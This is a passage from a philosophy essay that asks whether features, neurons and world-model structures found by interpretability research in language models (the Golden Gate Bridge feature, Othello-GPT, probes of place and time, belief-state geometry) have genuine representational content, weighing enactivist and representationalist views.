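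Egan disagrees with Hutto and Myin most sharply about people. She treats ordinary beliefs the same way. On her account, when we say that Sally believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in Sally, much as we use a number to pick out a temperature. Hutto and Myin think that Sally's mastery of public language gives her thoughts genuine content, which a network whose states merely covary with the weather lacks. For Egan, neither Sally's belief nor the network's state has its content essentially, so we have to compare them by what they do and by what we gain from describing them as being about rain.

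## Do linear features have content?

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of their language model Claude Sonnet that was strongly active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought the bridge into conversations about almost anything. They called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. That name could be short for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

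- The direction covaries with text about the bridge.
- Later layers use the direction, so changing it changes what the model writes.
- The direction is about the bridge, and not about something else that usually goes along with the bridge.
- The direction can be false, as a sentence about the bridge can.

Hutto and Myin could accept that the direction covaries with a property of the input and that the network uses it, but deny that the direction is ever false. Solving the hard problem of content for this one feature would require explaining how covariance and use make it possible for the direction to be false, without assuming content in the explanation.

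### Finding a direction and turning it up

The search for such features relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines it as the claim that a network encodes information in linear subspaces, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts in the space of activations. *Three Ideas and a Black Box* (Henry, 2026) says more plainly that a model stores each concept it has learned as a direction. The idea goes back to word vectors. If we take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen".

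Henry also describes a simple way to find a direction, using credibility as an example. He writes pairs of passages that differ only in credibility. In one passage he cites the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a vaccine, and in the other he writes that it is common sense that vaccines take years. He records the activation at the last token of each passage, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other.

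Some features may need more than one dimension, like the circle on which one network placed numbers to add them. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread say this would change little as long as features still behave linearly in the mathematical sense, but that they would have to start over if features don't. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts encoded non-linearly, so the linear representation hypothesis probably holds for many features but not all.

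Strictly speaking, the hypothesis is about vehicles. It describes the format in which a network keeps information, and it could be true even if none of that information amounted to content. The talk of "storing concepts" does imply content, as does Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, which describes a method for uncovering how a model "represents different concepts".

That method uses sparse autoencoders, and the bridge feature came from one. According to a summary in *i am the golden gate bridge*, a LessWrong discussion, the features it found in Claude Sonnet responded to their topics in several languages and in both text and images. The bridge feature's near neighbours included others related to San Francisco. The podcast episode *Finding Millions of Readable Concepts Inside a Real, Deployed AI Model* (2026) describes researchers turning the feature up to about ten times its natural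 maximum. The model stayed fluent but spoke as if it were the bridge, and when asked for a cookie recipe, it mentioned the Pacific and the bay.

The podcast's hosts say the model had become convinced of one false thing about itself. A radical enactivist would say that the researchers kept adding a large vector to the model's activations, which made text about the bridge much more likely. Both descriptions fit the transcripts, but only the hosts' description attributes a false belief to the model.

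### Neurons as candidate vehicles

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so the directions it finds may depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Neurons don't have this problem because they are already part of the model, but Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features together.

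Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to make that case and now thinks it was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he blames most of the mess in the early image model on a poor design for its later layers and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks many apparently unrelated jobs arise when a neuron's original job gradually expands. One neuron that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

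Other papers report similar results from different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied the specialised "expert" modules of another Qwen model, where switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

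Whether each neuron has one job isn't settled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts bear more on how many neurons researchers would have to read at once than on whether each has one job, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treated each neuron as contributing to several features.

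If Cammarata is right, the candidate vehicles depend less on an experimenter's settings than Williams and colleagues feared. That supports Egan's realism about vehicles, but not the claim that they have content. Counting a neuron's jobs requires deciding what counts as one job, and Cammarata says his figure would change depending on whether he grouped closely related idioms in two languages together or separately. Tigges and colleagues avoid some of these decisions by defining a neuron's role by what drives it and what later neurons do with its output. Hutto and Myin could accept every description of that kind without attributing content to the neuron.

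### Three descriptions of one feature

Suppose researchers test the bridge feature on 1,000 texts, of which 100 are about the bridge. The feature fires on 95 of those 100 and on 9 of the other 900, or 1%. These numbers are invented, but a feature this accurate would be very good.

Before anyone looks at the feature, the uncertainty about whether a text is about the bridge is

H = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

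The feature fires on 104 texts, 95 of which are about the bridge, so the remaining uncertainty for each of these texts is about 0.425 bits. It does not fire on the other 896, of which only 5 are about the bridge, so the remaining uncertainty for each of those is about 0.050 bits. The average is (0.104 × 0.425) + (0.896 × 0.050) ≈ 0.089 bits. The feature therefore carries about 0.469 − 0.089 = 0.38 bits of information about whether a text is about the bridge, which is roughly four-fifths of the initial 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

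Now suppose the same 100 texts are also the ones in which the words "Golden Gate Bridge" are likely to come next at the point where researchers read the activation. The calculation for "these words come next" uses the same counts and gives the same 0.38 bits. The result is also the same for "the bridge itself is under discussion", if that is true of the same texts. Mutual information depends only on which texts belong to the group, not on how we describe the group. A larger sample won't distinguish the descriptions if they still pick out the same texts.

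Unusual inputs can separate them:

| Input | The bridge itself is the subject | It is text about the bridge | The bridge's name comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay on the bridge's paint, in mid-sentence | yes | yes | no |
| A photograph of the bridge with no caption | yes | no | no |
| An article about a band called Golden Gate Bridge, just before the name | no | no | yes |

If the feature fires on the photograph, as the 2024 finding about images suggests it would, then "text about the bridge" is too narrow a description. We could widen it to "text or pictures of the bridge", but we would then need a new test, such as a photograph of the similar red suspension bridge in Lisbon. If the feature fired on that too, we could call this either a mistake about the Golden Gate or a correct response to big red suspension bridges, which is the same difficulty as with the frog and the fly.

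Whether a neuron in a language model has made an error can depend on how we label it. Cammarata mentions a neuron that fires on text about the *Titanic* and also seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its response to the Gospel would look like an error if the neuron were labelled "password-cracking software", but both responses are correct under the label "John comes next". The neuron's behaviour is the same under either label, and a theory of content is supposed to tell us which label is right.

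### What could choose between them

Interventions can rule out some descriptions of a feature. If the bridge feature only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely, amplifying it should have filled the cookie recipe with that phrase. Amplifying it also brought in the Pacific and the bay, so the feature has more to do with the topic than with one name. But this kind of intervention can't show whether "the bridge" or "text about the bridge" is the better description, because the model can only respond by writing text.

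How later layers use the feature might be a better guide to its content. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the activation, so any difference in its effects depends on what the rest of the network does with that vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of a model's internal states are available for many purposes. The model can report them, maintain them on request and reason with them, whereas much of its other processing runs automatically.

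Suppose the bridge feature belonged to this group. Researchers could ask the model for the bridge's colour, the county at its northern end and the number of letters in its name, and patch in another bridge's feature each time. If the answers about colour and county changed to match the new bridge but the letter count didn't, the network would be using the feature for facts about the bridge but not for facts about its name. This would be good evidence against the description in terms of words, but weaker evidence against "what people write about the bridge", since people mostly write that the bridge is orange because it is orange.

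Training history doesn't separate them either if they also coincided in the training text. Further training that rewards accuracy could separate them, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about what such training selects for.

Even if all this evidence together ruled out the other two descriptions and left only the bridge, radical enactivists could reply that the feature is at most directed at the bridge, as the frog's snap is directed at the fly. Choosing between the three descriptions tells us what the feature is about, in the third claim's sense. The fourth claim also needs a reason to say that the feature is false, and not just unusual, when it fires on a recipe for soup.

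A defender of content can answer that if the feature's function is to be active when the bridge is under discussion, then it misrepresents in the soup case. This returns to the dispute over whether a failure of function is ever an error.

### Structure in the network or in the probe

A more basic worry is whether the covariance and the use are facts about the network at all. As Harding warned, a large probe might compute the feature itself, and so decode it from almost any activation that preserves the input.

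Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the real accuracy minus the accuracy on this control:

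| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task but was far better at memorising. The control can also change how the layers compare. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe is reading the information from the network, though the network may still contain it.

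*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Later controls can be closer to the real task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

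Sutter and colleagues show that interventions don't always avoid the problem, even though the network itself has to produce the changed output. They studied causal abstraction, in which researchers write down a simple algorithm, find a map between its variables and the network's activations, and check that changing a variable has the same effect in both. For example, a story might introduce Ana and Ben and then say that Ben gave the book to someone. A simple algorithm could record the giver in one variable and output the other name. If researchers patch in the matching part of an activation from a story in which Ana is the giver, the network should switch its answer from "Ana" to "Ben".

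Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that would produce it;
- the order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the network's layers;
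- the network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from a layer, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that even a rock implements every computation of a certain kind if we are free to choose the mapping.

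The theorem only shows that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. On a task like the one about Ana and Ben, their non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on new examples in language models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, only once the model was fully trained, and they improved roughly as the model learned the task.

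This undermines the view that a successful intervention proves a representation whatever the map, but it somewhat supports linear features. Sutter and colleagues stress that networks may not encode everything linearly, so allowing only linear maps could miss real structure. But the restriction isn't only a convenience for researchers, because a neuron's weighted sum can read a linear feature directly, whereas an elaborate non-linear code would need further layers to unpack it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network contains its own explanation of what it does, and that a faithful account must match its activations layer by layer. Without limits on how we translate the activations, that test would be too easy to pass.

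Even a linear intervention can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical example. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs all lie within 3 units of a central point, with one activation 3 units to the right of that point and another 3 units above it. Copying the first activation's horizontal position into the second produces a point about 4.2 units from the centre, outside the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common methods, including patching with average differences and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, shift real networks away from their natural states.

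This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an unnatural state can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't. Grant and colleagues built small examples in which these pathways produced exactly the output the researcher had predicted. The experiment then seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network normally works, but it only shows what the network can do in an unnatural state. They also showed that an extra training objective can keep altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy, so the problem is partly fixable.

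Steering at ten times a feature's natural maximum is especially open to this objection. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports the results of pushing each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, by an amount comparable to the size of a typical activation, and asking "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it claim to be a smallpox virus, but it would be rash to conclude that the neuron normally means "I am a smallpox virus". Similarly, the steered model's claim to be the bridge shows that the feature has a powerful effect, but gentler changes within the natural range are better evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text.

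### What would move each side

Anyone who thinks the bridge feature has content should lose confidence if its label works only on the texts researchers used to choose it, or if its effects disappear when they keep the network within its natural range. It would also count against content if researchers could predict the results of new interventions just as well from descriptions of computational roles, like those of Tigges and colleagues, without mentioning what anything is about. The defender could then fall back on Egan's view that the label is a useful gloss. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps worked less well on untrained networks than on trained ones. If they had worked equally well, even the claim that training gave the network the relevant structure would have been in doubt.

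A more accurate probe would make little difference to radical enactivists, since they already accept covariance. The best evidence against them would come from cases in which the bridge, text about it and its name don't occur together. Before the experiment, one group of researchers could predict the network's behaviour by treating the feature as true or false about the bridge, while another group used only covariance, structure and causal role. If the first group did reliably better on new kinds of input, it would be hard to maintain that content explains nothing. Hutto and Myin could still ask what makes the feature false when it fires on soup, but scientists would have good reason to believe that it has content.

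## Do sequence models contain models of the world?

The bridge feature tracks a single topic. Some researchers report larger structures in sequence models, which are networks that learn to predict the next item in a list. In these structures, many parts of a network's activations together mirror a game board, a map or a set of odds. Philosophers who think networks have representations rely heavily on these experiments, because a structure that mirrors its subject part by part is harder to dismiss as a relay switch.

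### The Othello board

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written only as a list of squares. Before training, 93.29% of the network's top predictions were illegal moves, and afterwards almost none were.

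The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%. A small neural network used as a probe reached the 1.7% error rate that Goldstein and Levinstein cite. The same kind of probe got more than 25% of squares wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the probe could not have been working out the board by itself.

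To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read "black" there instead of "white". They let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or extra move as an error. They did this for 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game and 1,000 that could not:

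| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could arise in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not arise in legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Linear probes succeeded when they were trained to read whose disc was on a square instead of its colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained them to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for probes trained on black and white. Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so a disc that counts as "mine" is black on those turns and white on the others. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and no single weighted sum can do this. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc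 by adding a vector to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen. All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar.

These results count against one expectation that follows from Brooks's work, namely that a language model would reread the text as needed and keep no record of facts the text never states. Othello-GPT's activations track which discs have changed colour, although the lists of moves never state this. But the network records discs as "mine" and "yours", which is all it needs to find legal moves, and this fits Brooks's expectation that a system would register only what its task required.

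### A board or a list of rules?

Nanda and colleagues themselves found some support for the view that Othello-GPT relies on narrow rules. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer. From about the thirtieth move, halfway through a game, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut such as "empty and next to an opponent's disc" may be enough. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game.

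The network still used its internal board in these late positions. When the researchers edited that board, the average error fell from 1.988 to 0.112. A network can therefore have both shortcuts and an internal board.

Finding many narrow rules wouldn't by itself show that the network had no model of the board, because the rules of Othello are narrow too. A move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one of eight directions, a run of the opponent's discs starts next to that square and ends at one of the player's own. Counting every direction and every possible length of run for the 60 squares that players can fill gives 960 patterns. A network that checked all 960 would be following the rules of the game, and it would need the state of each square. The sceptical reading is stronger where a rule goes straight from the list of moves to a prediction.

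The network may also use shortcuts to work out the board position. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, so it can't replay a long game one move at a time the way a person with a real board would.

### Places, dates and odds

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in Llama-2, Meta's family of language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. The figure was only 36% for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in historical figures' dates of death.

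Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model had one direction for "in France", another for "in Peru" and so on. A linear probe could assign each direction the coordinates of the middle of that country, which would place every French town near the middle of France. The model would then encode which country each town was in but not where the countries were.

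To test this, they trained probes without any places from a given country, then used them to locate that country's places. For each place, they measured what share of other places had predicted locations closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Leaving the country out of training raised this share from 7% to 16%, while guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features, and they admit that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same pattern.

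They also intervened on single neurons in the smallest model. Fixing one neuron at different values changed the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book. Switching off another neuron did the most harm to predictions like "Europe" as the last word of a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. But a model could predict "Europe" from a feature for the continent, so the second result doesn't show that it uses distances on a map.

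Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied networks whose ideal internal structure they could calculate in advance. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and produce a token at each step. One example produces 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can use the tokens to work out the odds of being at each stage. Statisticians call these odds a belief state, but the term doesn't imply that anyone holds a belief.

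After reading "01", the reader knows that the random bit comes next, followed by 0. After reading "10", the reader should consider the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. So in both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose this difference.

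Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on two more complicated processes. One had three hidden states, and the theory predicted that its belief states would form an intricate fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's activations, each a list of 64 numbers, reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

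The second process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's activations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). So training the network to predict the next token produced structure that matters only for predicting later ones. For this process, the structure appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers. They didn't test whether either network used such structure.

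### Good predictions from the wrong structure

A network can predict very well without a coherent model of what it is predicting. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi routes. When two routes have reached the same point on the way to the same destination, the same turns should be possible after both. A network trained on random walks through the streets passed this test 100% of the time when the researchers considered only the next turn, but 50% of the time when they considered longer sequences of turns. If a network allows a series of turns after one route but rules it out after another that ends in the same place, its predictions don't fit any single street map.

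They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT by replacing some of the network's moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games continued almost perfectly. The version trained on championship games failed immediately, although Li and colleagues had used a probe to read over 90% of its squares correctly. A network can therefore fail on unfamiliar games even when a probe can read the board from it.

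In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force of gravity at each point of an orbit. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly, and the formulas the researchers fitted to its predictions were nonsensical and differed between samples of the data.

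This test examines how a network generalises from a little new training, on the assumption that a network with a model of the world will use that model in cases the training didn't cover. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits using ellipses before Newton explained those orbits with a law of gravity. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses could fail the test and still have a model of how planets move, so the result is good evidence that the network lacks a Newtonian model but weaker evidence that it lacks any model at all.

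In a similar test on Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave boards arbitrary labels, trained networks on a few of them and looked at how the networks labelled the rest. The networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next. The editing experiments still show that Othello-GPT uses the board when it predicts moves, but this result suggests that the networks don't mainly draw on the board when they learn something new.

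### What would count as a world model

Part of this disagreement comes from using "world model" both for a structure inside a network and for an ability to cope with new situations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define the first. Suppose two people are playing Othello. We can find out the state of the board by looking at it. Or we can write down the moves, feed them into a network, stop at some layer and read the board from the activations with a simple probe. The layer contains a model of the board if both methods give the same answer. In symbols,

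φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

where w is the state of the world, α turns it into data (here the list of moves), f₁ is the network up to the chosen layer, g is the probe and φ gives the simplified state we are interested in (here the board). Both g and φ have to be simple, or almost anything would qualify.

They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple probe could read it directly from the data, and *emergent* if none could read it from the network's output. It is *causal* if its state helps determine what the network does. Applied to the experiments above, these conditions give roughly the following results:

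| Structure | Learned? | Emergent? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's board | Very likely, since probes do far worse on an untrained network | Yes, since different boards can allow the same moves | Yes, alongside some shortcuts |
| Llama-2's map | Unsettled | Probably, but untested | Partly, for a few neurons |
| Belief states, three-state process | Probably, since the fit improved with training | Doubtful, since next-token predictions preserve the same distances | Untested |
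| Belief states, matching-bits process | Probably, since the fit improved with training | Yes, since different belief states can give the same prediction | Untested |

Counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough geographical information, so it is still unclear how to interpret Llama-2's map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say it would take more work to show that the model had learned the map and not just preserved the information in those counts.

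Their definition concerns what is inside a network, so perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee a world model. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Othello-GPT, on the other hand, can have a world model that explains only part of what it does. The experiments on taxi routes and orbits therefore don't directly contradict the definition, but they show why a world model in this sense may be less impressive than it sounds.

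### The tides and the moon

None of the conditions mentions truth. Many philosophers turn to structural representation to get from a world model to content. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin explains structural similarity as a one-to-one correspondence that preserves a pattern of relations. If one dot on a map of Europe is above another, the first city is north of the second. He lists three other features of ordinary maps that philosophers look for in the head. The user can exploit the similarity, use the map when the territory is out of reach, and discover that the map is wrong when it misleads them.

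By this standard, Llama-2's map and the belief states are the clearest cases of structural similarity, because distances between activations mirror distances between places or between belief states. The 64 squares that can be read from Othello-GPT's activations might be only separate indicators. Li and colleagues found that the probe vectors for neighbouring squares were arranged somewhat like the board, but a jumbled version of the grid also appeared in an untrained network. Othello-GPT does better on exploitation, because its predictions depend on the states of the squares.

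Defenders of structural representation often argue that a structure can mirror its target more or less closely, so it can be more or less accurate, so it has content. In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reject the inference from closeness to accuracy. The level of the tide changes with the moon's position relative to the earth, so we can use it to say something true or false about where the moon is, but the tide level is not itself true or false of the moon. The same goes for the mercury in a thermometer and the temperature. We can make true claims on the basis of a similarity without the similarity itself being true or false of anything.

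Later layers of Othello-GPT use the board, whereas nothing in the sea uses the tide to keep track of the moon. This difference is a fair objection to the example but not to the view, because Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, like Hutto and Myin, accept that a similarity can guide behaviour and explain its success. They deny that this makes the similarity accurate or inaccurate. They also ask for evidence that a system uses a map-like structure *as a map*, including in the case of place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is at particular locations.

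Radical enactivists could therefore accept all the numerical results of the Othello experiments. On their view, a researcher's statement that "the network has E6 as black" can be true or false, but the activation it describes can't.

Radical enactivists have the most trouble explaining the result for boards that couldn't arise in legal play. No training game contained such a position, so nothing in the network had ever covaried with one. They can reply that the state of each square covaried with its own part of the activations, and that the later layers combine these parts in a way that training favoured. That is reasonable, but they also have to explain why the combination gives the right moves on boards that never occurred in training. Matthen had this kind of case in mind when he argued that content lies in how states interact. The simplest answer is that the later layers apply the rules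 of Othello to whatever board the activations specify. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto would object to the word "specify", though they could say "correspond to" without changing the prediction.

### Correspondence with the world or with text

Iwan Williams defends a more demanding version of structural representation in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He agrees that similarity alone isn't enough. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help the frog. For a correspondence to give a system's states content, the system's processing has to respond to the relations between those states, and its success has to depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

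His example of the first condition comes from Merullo and colleagues (2024), who studied how language models name capital cities. When a model answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland, certain layers add a vector to the activation. Adding the same vector while the model was processing other countries pushed the output from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the model was responding to a relation between vectors and not just to each vector separately.

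The second condition is harder to meet, because these models take in and produce only text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It might send a sensible reply about coconuts without being able to think about coconuts. Similarly, a language model's map of the world might be a map of how people use place names, and it might resemble geography because people write about real places. This doubt is closely related to the doubt about whether Llama-2 had learned its map.

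Iwan Williams argues that this depends partly on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks training on human feedback can change the task from predicting probable words to answering correctly. But even a model whose only task is prediction might use facts about the world to predict text. For example, it might work out the correct capital and then adjust its answer to imitate someone bad at geography.

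He proposes an experiment to tell the two possibilities apart. People may mention Sydney alongside Australia more often than Canberra, so the real relations between countries and their capitals don't quite match the statistics of text. Researchers could change a layer's activations to fit the real relations more closely, then to fit the statistics of text more closely, and see which change improved performance more. For a model trained only on text, they would have to measure performance by how well it predicted words, even if the words were false.

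Chen and colleagues (2023) have done part of this. They pushed two language models' activations away from the coordinates a probe associated with a city, and the models became significantly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. As Williams points out, they didn't try the same intervention on a structure taken from word statistics, so the models could have been using that structure instead.

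A similar experiment on Othello-GPT would use pairs of boards that allow the same moves now but different moves after the next turn. Researchers would swap the network's activations for one board with those for the other, then continue the game. The network's later predictions should change if it uses the board, but not if it tracks only the currently legal moves.

Such experiments could show which correspondence a network relies on. They give a radical enactivist no reason to accept that relying on a correspondence gives the network's states content. Williams doesn't claim that they do, since he assumes for the sake of argument that structural theories of content are correct. If the capitals experiment favoured real geography, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could accept that the model's success depended on a match with the world and not just with text, but they would still deny that a mismatch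 made any of its activations false.

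## Tasks about what is absent or abstract

Watt's governor responds to a running engine, and Brooks's robots steered around chairs in the room. Clark and Toribio (1994) argued in *Doing without representing?* that examples like these are too easy to support a general conclusion about minds. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns something that gives the thinker no signal that could guide behaviour directly. That thing may be absent, like tomorrow's breakfast or a house that burned down years ago. It may instead be abstract, meaning that its signals have little in common. For example, the Pope's belongings include a ring, robes and a staff, and nothing about their appearance marks them as his.

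In one of their examples, a macaque that grooms a high-ranking female can often count on her support in a fight. Others that have seen the grooming avoid fighting that macaque, even long after the grooming has stopped. Since the grooming can no longer be guiding them, Clark and Toribio inferred that the monkeys probably have something inside them that stands in for it. Similarly, anyone who can pick out the Pope's belongings would have to bring many different-looking inputs under one inner state, which then guides what the person does. Clark and Toribio allowed that someone might find an explanation without representations, but complained that nobody had done so for problems of this kind.

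### Does absence make a difference?

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, describe a woman who has to walk around a sideboard to cross her hallway. One day someone removes it, but the lights are off and she walks the same curve. If she had no representation of the sideboard while it was there, its removal can hardly have given her one. They argue similarly about mental images. Many researchers think picturing something reuses the processes involved in seeing it. People who picture an object make some of the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it, and moving their eyes at random disrupts the image. So if seeing doesn't involve representations, picturing need not either.

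To discuss abstract things, Degenaar and Myin use the example of a small piece of iron. Someone can move it by pushing it, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it. These different causes have the same effect, but the iron's movement doesn't represent any of them.

The iron matches only half of Clark and Toribio's description, because nothing then uses its movement. But use isn't enough for representation either, as the governor's arms showed, so Degenaar and Myin are right that absence and abstractness don't prove representation by themselves. The sideboard example is more limited than it looks, though, because the woman is repeating what she did when the sideboard was there. It doesn't cover tasks like planning a route through an unfamiliar building, where there is no earlier behaviour to repeat.

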